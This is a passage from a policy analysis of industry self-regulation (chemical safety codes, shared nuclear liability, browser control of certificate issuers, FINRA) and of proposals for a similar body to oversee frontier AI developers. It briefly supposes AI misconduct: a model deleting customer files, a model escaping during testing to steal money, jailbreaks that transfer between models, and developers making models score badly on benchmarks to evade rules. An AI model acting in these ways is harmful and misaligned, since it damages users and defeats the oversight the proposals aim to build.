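The same researchers found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which examined 2,963 factories from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 factories, a fall of 69.3 per cent. The estimated fall was 85.9 per cent for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes.

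These figures need some caution. They count only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, of which there were 304. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more of these accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 factories against 1.12. The benefit appears only when a statistical model is used to estimate what members' rate would have been without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, almost four times the non-members' rate.

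To make that estimate, the researchers used the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut these emissions anyway could join the programme at little extra cost. The researchers argue that the rules did not affect accidents directly, since equipment that cleans factory exhaust does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding. This is reasonable, but companies that handle many hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous factories in ways the data do not capture.

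Two of the model's estimates are inconsistent. It estimates that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 factories, but 6.70 accidents involving chemical processes or related rule breaches, which are only some of that total. The main effects are also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than researchers usually require. A simpler method, which matched members with similar-looking non-members, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 factories, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Responsible Care probably did reduce accidents in its early years, but by much less than 69 per cent if the simpler method is nearer the truth.

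A programme with so little enforcement could plausibly improve safety without reducing pollution. Accidents cost a company money through lawsuits, insurance and lost production, and managers can prevent some of them just by being more careful. Workers also want to avoid injury. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive equipment, and many of the emissions in the data were legal. So the gain from ignoring the code (g in the compliance condition) was small for safety and large for pollution. A signed annual report and some pressure from fellow executives may be enough to get a company to take safety measures that already serve its interests, but not to make it cut emissions at its own expense.

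For AI developers, this suggests that a code without penalties would work best at preventing failures that embarrass the developer or lose it money, such as a model deleting a customer's files. It would do less to make a developer delay a profitable release that mainly endangers other people.

### Outside certification changed little

The lack of outside checks seemed to be a weakness. In 1992 a campaigning group telephoned 192 participating factories and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The association introduced a form of peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for violations of regulations. From 2005 it required members to obtain certification from an outside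 auditor, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years.

Two studies tested whether members improved more than non-members after the certification requirement began, as they should have if certification worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 factories from 1996 to 2010. Li and her colleagues reported in 2014 that an earlier version of this work had found a reduction, so the result seems sensitive to the method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 factories over the same period.

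Accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. Safety may also have had less room to improve. The 2014 paper found that Responsible Care membership as a whole did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found a benefit for 1988 to 2001. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains may have come mostly from early members, or that the rest of the industry later caught up.

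Another explanation is that the auditors certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. A company could have an excellent system for pursuing an undemanding goal. The audits under the White House accord of 2026 have the same weakness.

The programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The report gives no figure for non-members, so the reduction may again be part of a wider trend.

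INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters and both used pressure from fellow executives, but a chemical company that ignored its peers had much less to fear than a nuclear operator that did the same. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, concluded from INPO's example that a similar body for drilling should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

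### Could AI developers share liability?

A court could order an AI developer to pay for harm its model caused, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid in full. The developer therefore has little financial reason to worry about damage that exceeds the value of its assets. Under shared residual liability, the other leading developers would pay what the responsible one could not.

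Suppose a model causes $100 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $40 billion. Five other developers split the remaining $60 billion and pay $12 billion each. Because each could lose $12 billion if a rival's model is unsafe, it might demand an inspection before agreeing to share the risk. The responsible developer still loses everything it has. Price-Anderson is more lenient, since the owner of the damaged reactor bears the damage to its own plant but otherwise pays only its insurance premium and an equal share of the rest.

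Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that this arrangement would be private regulation, in which companies bargain one to one over safety and the public has no say. He also argues that, without a complicated insurance system, it would not address moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when others will pay. A developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, or pay out its cash to shareholders, and leave more of the bill for its rivals. The pool would need to require each member to keep a minimum sum available, and someone would have to check that it did.

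If six developers split the damage equally, each would bear a sixth of it, compared with about 1 per cent for the owner of one reactor among 95, so each would have a much stronger reason to watch the others. But six developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each to raise the $15 billion that reactor owners can supply at $158 million per reactor. If one developer went bankrupt, the other five would owe $3 billion each.

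Several members might also fail together. A fault in one reactor usually leaves the others able to run and earn money, though a shared design flaw could close many at once. A jailbreak that works on one AI model often works on others, so the companies meant to pay for a disaster could face claims of their own. Investors might abandon the whole industry after a catastrophe, just when members owed the pool money. Price-Anderson reduces the strain on members by spreading payments over years, but victims then wait longer for compensation.

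Some damage would be more than any pool could cover. Members would have to pay premiums in advance, because after the worst disasters there may be nobody left to collect. A pool could charge riskier members more each year, but only if it could identify them. A developer outside the pool, perhaps in another country, could also cause a disaster without having paid anything.

Private insurers have the same difficulty judging risk. Thomas points to cybersecurity, where the data are secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. After decades of failure, insurers have recently made customers safer mainly by insisting on basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login and prompt software updates. Insurers could probably demand equally basic precautions from AI developers, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

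The insurance that AI firms could buy in 2025 and 2026 covered more ordinary losses. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for companies sued because an AI tool performed badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started selling cover for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard, an arrangement that resembles the link between NEIL and INPO on a small scale. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though accounts differed on the amount. That is less than the $500 million that every American nuclear site carries.

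Other insurers were trying to avoid the risk. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business insurance. Such exclusions could help a pool by leaving developers with nowhere else to buy cover, as happened in nuclear power, where ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents. But the NRC requires nuclear operators to have insurance to run a reactor. An AI developer that found a mutual insurer's inspections too demanding could release its model uninsured, unless the law or its largest customers required it to have cover.

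## Web certificate issuers: browsers that expel even large firms

A company that issues website certificates needs the approval of the firms that make web browsers to reach any users. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the issuers they trust, and they have used those lists to drive several issuers out of the business, including one of the largest. An AI developer does not need similar approval from an insurer to reach its users.

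### What a certificate proves

Suppose a woman types her bank's address into a browser. The browser needs to know that the computer that answers belongs to the bank, not to a thief who has intercepted the connection. It finds out as follows:

1. The bank creates a private key, a very large secret number, and a matching public key that it can show to anyone.
2. It asks a certificate authority (an issuer) to confirm that the public key belongs to its web address. The issuer checks that the bank controls the address.
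3. The issuer uses a private key of its own to sign a certificate that links the address to the bank's public key.
4. The browser checks the signature against its maker's list of trusted issuers. If the issuer is not on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning.

Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that the system relies on the issuers on a browser's trusted list to operate properly. In general, any of them can sign a certificate for any address. Even if a bank chooses an excellent issuer, a thief who breaks into the worst one on the list can still obtain a certificate in the bank's name. The bank can't protect itself by changing issuers, so competition does little to punish a careless one.

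### Common rules, separate decisions

Issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's Baseline Requirements cover how issuers check applicants, protect their keys and cancel (revoke) faulty certificates. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and a majority of the browser makers.

Each browser maker decides under its own policy whether to remove an issuer from its list, and the Forum cannot do so for them. Google keeps an issuer only if its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Browser makers can also impose rules that the Forum has rejected. In 2019 issuers voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit for its own browser a few months later, and issuers had to follow it.

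In December 2026 Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting issuers' P-256 keys, a common type, as part of preparing for quantum computers (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Kade checked 64 big websites and found that eight, including Google's own Gmail, would trigger a Chrome warning (*Chrome P-256 Certificate Warning*, 2026).

Browser makers have more power than issuers because they control access to the people who visit websites, much as card networks have more power than merchants. A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so an issuer can lose most of its customers if a single browser maker drops it. The browser maker loses little, since websites can get certificates elsewhere, often for free. In the compliance condition, q and L are therefore both high. The two groups overlap, however, because Google also issues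 certificates, so some of the issuers it judges are its competitors.

### DigiNotar and the warning in Iran

A hacker got into the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. The hacker obtained 531 false certificates, including one for Google's addresses. Up to 300,000 people in Iran may have had their connections intercepted, and investigators found that DigiNotar lacked basic security controls (iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*).

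DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find but did not warn the public. The attack came to light because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's genuine keys and warned a Gmail user in Iran, who asked about the warning on a Google forum. The false Google certificate was public knowledge by the evening of 29 August, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security firm Fox-IT.

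Browser makers started removing DigiNotar almost at once, because they could not give websites months of notice while someone might still be using the false certificates. But the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, and at its request browser makers initially kept trusting the certificates for those sites. The government withdrew its confidence in DigiNotar a few days later, and Microsoft then delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace the certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

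### Public logs

Browser makers caught DigiNotar partly by luck, because Chrome had a list of permitted issuers for only a few websites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that issuers have signed.

An issuer submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome has required these timestamps for all new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now require them too. The logs link their entries mathematically, so outsiders can tell if an operator deletes or alters one. A company can search the logs for its web address to find certificates it did not request. Jxck points out that this leaves an attacker with no good choice, because browsers reject unlogged certificates and the victim can see logged ones.

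The logs raise p, the chance of detection, without any inspector visiting the issuer. They cover every certificate that works in the main browsers, whereas an auditor examines a sample. Independent researchers and the issuer's competitors can search the logs.

Public logs expose a false certificate only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer, Fina, signed 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a service run by Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025 because its own monitoring had failed. Logs also reveal a false certificate only after an issuer has signed it. Helme (2026) warns in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that much software other than browsers never checks the logs.

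### Symantec

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. It came from Symantec, whose brands had issued more than 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates. Symantec said that employees had created it during testing, but its later searches found more than 2,600 improper test certificates. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016.

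In January 2017 a researcher searching the logs found more Symantec certificates that the address owners had not requested. Two months later Google proposed a severe penalty, which Böck (2017) describes in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. Google had found that Symantec let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on the Chrome team, put the number of mis-issued certificates at 30,000 or more, and Symantec "strongly object[ed]" to Google's action, according to CircleID (2017).

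Symantec said the correct figure was 127, the number of certificates it had identified as wrong. Google's figure of 30,000 covered the certificates that had gone through the partners' unreliable checks. It overstates the known errors but is a fair measure of the risk, because nobody could be sure which of those certificates were sound.

Google first planned to shorten the life of Symantec certificates accepted by Chrome from 33 months to nine over six versions of the browser, and to remove their premium status for at least a year. Fordham's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017) gives the timetable. After months of argument on public forums, Google and Symantec agreed on a different plan in July, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017). From the spring of 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when full logging began.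 That October, it would reject the rest from Symantec's old systems. Websites therefore had between nine and 15 months to replace their certificates.

Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, a rival issuer, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in DigiCert. Symantec's shareholders lost much less than DigiNotar's, and the prospect of such a sale makes expulsion a weaker deterrent. But Symantec's size only delayed its expulsion. Google insisted on replacing Symantec's whole system even though it served about a third of the market, whereas card networks let Heartland keep operating after its breach.

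### Entrust

Browsers expelled Entrust over a series of mistakes not known to have harmed anyone. In March 2024 Entrust learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The rules gave it five days to revoke them. Entrust argued that the omission had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would disrupt customers. It kept issuing faulty ones and proposed changing the rule instead. By 1 May it had revoked only 55 per cent of the affected certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*.

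In a public letter that month, Mozilla called the incidents "relatively minor initially" but said Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. Entrust had promised in 2020, after similar failures, to revoke faulty certificates on time. Mozilla asked for a detailed report by 7 June, and Entrust delivered one. Members of Mozilla's mailing list then compared it line by line with the 2020 promises and found that it repeated several of them. One critic said a new "change control board", which Entrust had marked as complete, amounted to a list of people.

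On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. Apple and Mozilla set similar dates. Websites had more than four months' notice, and certificates issued before the deadline kept working until they expired. Chrome uses the logs' timestamps to tell which certificates existed before the deadline, so an issuer cannot evade it by backdating new ones. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo.

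Browsers have good reason to punish an issuer for being slow to fix a harmless fault. An issuer that can't replace 26,668 certificates in five days when little is at stake may not manage it when someone has stolen a key. A comparable rule for AI developers would test, before any emergency, how quickly a company can withdraw a model.

### Removals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Google said Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary after 31 July, again for repeated compliance failures. Mozilla (2025) told the Forum in June that it planned to respond faster to reported problems and ask issuers more follow-up questions.

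The next removal was much more urgent. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian issuer, were too weak. A private key should be a random number more than 100 digits long, but all eight were below 256, and one was 4. Helme worked them out on his laptop in less than a second. Anyone else could have done the same since April 2025 and used the keys to impersonate any website.

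Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys within hours, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that, according to Otto (2026) in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. The browser makers blocked the keys because Sectigo had also vouched for them, so browsers would still have trusted them through Sectigo if only eMudhra had been removed. No certificate signed with the keys had ever appeared in the logs, so Chrome would have rejected any forgery by default, but other software had no such protection.

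eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the business, which supplied only 1 per cent of its revenue. Its shares had already fallen 40 per cent. Google then asked how the company managed its keys and was not satisfied with the answers. It set a deadline of 16 November for new certificates under eMudhra's last trusted root, the master certificate from which its others derived their authority, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

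### What the auditors missed

Issuers must undergo regular outside audits to stay on the browsers' lists. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar against a European standard before the break-in. Symantec's audits did not stop its partners' poor checks, which had gone on for years. eMudhra said the flaw there had persisted through two independent audits (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

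Mozilla's records suggest that audits uncover few of the problems that become public. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, sorted the 136 incidents that were open at some point between January and 20 May 2024. Only six came under "Audit Delays and Findings", which also covers late audits. Auditors may prompt issuers to fix faults that never appear in such a list. Still, the DigiNotar and eMudhra failures were so basic that one might have expected an auditor to catch them.

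### Power without an appeal

Symantec complained that Google had singled it out when other issuers had also made mistakes. eMudhra's chairman said that social media had brought scrutiny "out of proportion" to the unit's place in the company, and India's technology ministry accused some accounts of fear-mongering. A few companies write the policies, judge the issuers and enforce their own decisions, and an issuer that loses its place has no independent body to appeal to.

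The same objection came up during the Entrust dispute, when a member of Mozilla's mailing list suggested that Mozilla forbid issuers from charging extra for automatic renewal. Another member warned against "fiddling with the market". Mike Shaver, an early leader of the Mozilla project, answered that Mozilla exists partly to do that, and that an issuer's main responsibility is to the web's users, not its customers. Another participant doubted that the issuers' shareholders, or the law in their countries, would agree.

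Browser makers can also point out that they publish their policies and most of the evidence, and that issuers reply in public. Each browser maker decides independently, which also matters under antitrust law. These practices make a baseless expulsion easier to expose, and every issuer described here admitted at least part of what it had done wrong. But Google's test, which weighs an issuer's value against its risk, is loose enough to justify removing almost anyone, and Chrome is so widely used that an issuer could hardly survive on the other browsers alone. A 2024 European Union law limits this power by requiring browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-approved issuers, though browsers may still act on well-founded security concerns.

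### Who could refuse an AI model?

Cloud hosts have the most power over AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and sell other companies' models to businesses. A host could refuse any model whose developer had not entered its safety tests in a public log.

But these hosts have much more to lose than a browser maker does. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. A host that expelled a developer it had invested in would lose rent and reduce the value of its stake. All three hosts also develop models themselves, so a host that expelled any other developer would be removing a competitor, and that developer could reasonably question its motives.

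A developer also needs only one willing host, whereas an issuer needs every major browser to trust it. If Amazon refused to host a model, Microsoft could host it instead, and a developer such as xAI, which has its own data centres, might need neither. Hosts would have to act together to exclude a developer, which would raise antitrust questions that a browser maker acting alone largely avoids.

Apple and Google could remove a developer's app from their phone stores, but people could still use the model through a website. The stores have also been reluctant to act against large firms. In January 2026 three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users made sexual images of real people without their consent, but both apps stayed available.

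Large customers have power closer to that of the browser makers, because a bank or government department can usually switch to another developer without much expense or disruption. However, they use this power for their own purposes. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop limits on military use. A bank would have good reason to reject a model that leaked its clients' data, but much less reason to reject one that could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

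## Stockbrokers, and the plan for a similar body for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation, is the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for American stockbrokers, which means it is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It can expel a brokerage firm. The firm can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates American financial markets, and after that to a federal court, whereas a certificate issuer dropped from a browser's list has no independent body to appeal to. In 2026 Google, the US Treasury secretary and others proposed a body similar to FINRA for frontier AI developers.

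### How FINRA polices brokers

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. Thomas puts its membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's. The money comes from industry fees.

Suppose a firm has been charging its customers fees that it never told them about. FINRA would usually deal with it as follows:

1. Examiners find the fees during an inspection, or a customer complains.
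2. FINRA's staff investigate. They can demand records and testimony, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership for that alone.
3. The firm may settle. If it contests the charge, a hearing panel decides whether it broke the rules.
4. The panel can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individual brokers from the industry.
5. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

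Expulsion ends a firm's business with the public, so L in the compliance condition can equal the firm's entire value. Punishment also depends less on members' willingness to punish each other than in most industry codes, because FINRA's salaried staff bring the cases and lose no customers by doing so.

The SEC, a government agency, can step in to change FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties or prosecute brokers itself. The Cato Institute recounts how this power grew. Congress created the SEC in 1934 but left the stock exchanges to run most of their own affairs. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But the exchanges did not regulate themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and penalties subject to the SEC's approval or review.

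FINRA can still change its rules quickly. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

### Small fines and missed frauds

In March 2025 FINRA fined two units of the trading app Robinhood $26 million, partly over weak checks on money laundering, and ordered $3.75 million in repayments to customers. The fine was less than 1 per cent of Robinhood's 2024 revenue of nearly $3 billion. FINRA's fines against all firms and brokers totalled roughly $50 million to $90 million a year between 2022 and 2024.

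A severe maximum penalty does little to deter a large firm that expects only a fine. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that FINRA's fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. It also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, it labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

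FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed to stop its members from overcharging the public. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in many popular shares avoided quoting odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After academics exposed the pattern in 1994, the SEC required the association to put more outsiders on its board.

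Bernard Madoff's fraud was the worst failure. His brokerage had belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and he had held senior posts in the industry's institutions. He also ran a separate advisory business, where he invented trades for his clients. Their statements showed about $65 billion when he confessed in December 2008. FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, but a committee of its board concluded in 2009 that examiners had missed chances to investigate further. The committee also found that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion.

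The SEC, which served as the backstop, also failed to uncover Madoff's fraud, although it had received detailed complaints about him for years. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers.

### The limits on expelling a firm

A dispute between FINRA and Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, tested how much power a private body may have over its members. In 2022 a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine for taking improper fees from customers and ordered it to stop charging them. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and began a faster proceeding, in which expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

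Alpine sued and won on this point in November 2024. The D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024) temporarily barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had missed the deadline to seek review.

The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a public agency keeps control. The law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close. If the SEC reviews the expulsion only after the firm has closed, overturning it may come too late to save the firm. In practice, a private corporation would have made the final decision on whether the firm could exist, which the court thought was probably unlawful.

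All three judges agreed about expulsion but split two to one over Alpine's broader attack on FINRA's authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* calls the ruling relatively narrow but a possible sign of wider constitutional trouble for FINRA. But the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and a district court dismissed the rest of its challenge in 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA has since changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect.

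The doctrine restricts power that comes from the government. Google can remove a certificate issuer from Chrome's list without asking an agency, because it is deciding which certificates its own browser accepts. An AI body that companies joined by choice would probably have similar freedom. But if a law barred developers from releasing a frontier model without membership, expelling a developer could close its business, and an agency would probably have to review the expulsion before it took effect.

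Such a review could leave a dangerous model on the market for weeks. A statute could avoid this by letting the agency suspend the model immediately while it considers the developer's appeal, since the doctrine limits private bodies, not agencies. The agency would then need enough technical staff of its own to act quickly.

### From an article to a draft order

In April 2026 Thomas proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum, which has no published power to discipline its members, into a self-regulatory organization (SRO). A new agency would supervise it, and every developer above certain thresholds would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

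Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

The government was already stepping in without such a system. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to models before release (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Later that month the administration's use of export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models. OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request before releasing a model. Both companies called the measures excessive, according to Claims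 Journal. A standing body with published rules began to look more attractive to them.

On 25 June Google published its plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Until the FARO had its own standards, professional auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed the safety framework it had written for itself. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a significantly new model, a developer would also have to declare that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later.

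Google's early audits would therefore share a weakness with the White House accord of September 2026, since a company could pass by meeting a lax standard of its own. They would still improve on the accord, because an outside body would see the results. Google has not made clear whether developers could refuse the audits. The white paper describes SROs as enforcing binding rules, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, refers to "independent, voluntary audits".

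OpenAI and Anthropic published their own federal plans in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a national legal framework rather than reliance on voluntary commitments. Anthropic preferred a government regulator to an industry body. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google was the only one of the three companies to adopt the FINRA model.

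Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train models to pass them.

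Hassabis went further than Google's white paper by suggesting that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treats this as one of the plan's main powers. Hassabis's essay does not explain who would order a slowdown or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. A joint slowdown would address the race more directly than testing, but it would be the hardest power to use because the developers closest to a breakthrough would lose the most.

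Rival executives welcomed Hassabis's proposal. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had opposed most AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Their support is less informative than it looks, because Hassabis had left out most of the details that could cost a company money.

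Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal, which carried the report, it was unclear how the body would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

Officials then drafted an executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports, citing two people who had seen a draft, that it called for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models. The order had stalled by August. In September the administration obtained the voluntary accord instead, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body. By early December Trump had not announced an order creating an SRO.

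### Where the plans differ

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, until a test of ability replaces this | The same starting point could apply | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Undisclosed |
| Board | Independent majority; members elect the industry seats | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undisclosed |
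| Testing | Before any use, including inside the company | Yearly audits of procedures, later of models | Up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
| Penalties | Extra tests or monitoring; the agency handles suspensions and large fines | None specified | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Undisclosed |
| Foreign models | Need certification, but their developers get no vote | Countries would accept one another's checks | Same rules as American models | Undisclosed |
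| Open-weight models | Only those on a government register | No separate rule | Same rules as closed models | Undisclosed |
| Supervisor | A new agency within the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government; no agency named | SEC |

The membership threshold in the first two plans is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, as both Google and Thomas accept. Training methods keep improving, so each year a developer may need fewer operations to build an equally capable model and could stay below the threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks measure ability directly, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to make its models score badly on them.

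The timing of safety tests matters as much as membership. A test just before release comes too late if the model causes harm while its developer is still using it privately, as happened in several of the incidents that led to the September accord. Only Thomas's July design explicitly requires a model to pass safety tests before its developer uses it internally.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the hardest to cover. Their developers may be abroad and may gain nothing by cooperating. Thomas would therefore put the duty on whoever offers the model to American customers. That company could use only models on the government's register, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Cloud hosts could not offer foreign closed models without certification. A determined individual could still download a banned model, but Thomas argues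 that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. Kahn points out that the plan would also miss a foreign state that built a dangerous model for its own army, since that state would have no need to sell the model in the United States.

Thomas also changed his mind about the board between April and July. He had first given each developer a seat, but now wanted members to elect a smaller group, so that no company could easily push through rules that suited it alone. Independent directors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. A new independent director would need the support of both the independent and industry directors, and only the board could dismiss a director.

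The supervisor could require the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, then write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. Thomas based these powers on those of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can order the SRO for the electricity grid to propose a standard, and the SEC, which can rewrite the rules of the bodies it oversees. Without such a threat, an industry body could write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. The supervisor could also punish a developer directly, or punish the SRO for failing to do so.

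### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

A government could also attract members by offering them protection from certain lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a public commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would receive the protection.

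Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to empty people's bank accounts, and the victims sue the company for failing to prevent it. Under Ball's plan, they could not win if a licensed body had certified the company, unless the company had behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The company would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and stole the money. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers generally do not pay for crimes their customers commit.

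Competition among the private bodies might improve their methods, but developers might also choose the most lenient one. Ball's safeguard is a shared penalty. If a body ignores its members' violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection. Because a careful developer could lose its protection through another member's violations, it would have a reason to avoid lax bodies and to watch the other members of the one it joined.

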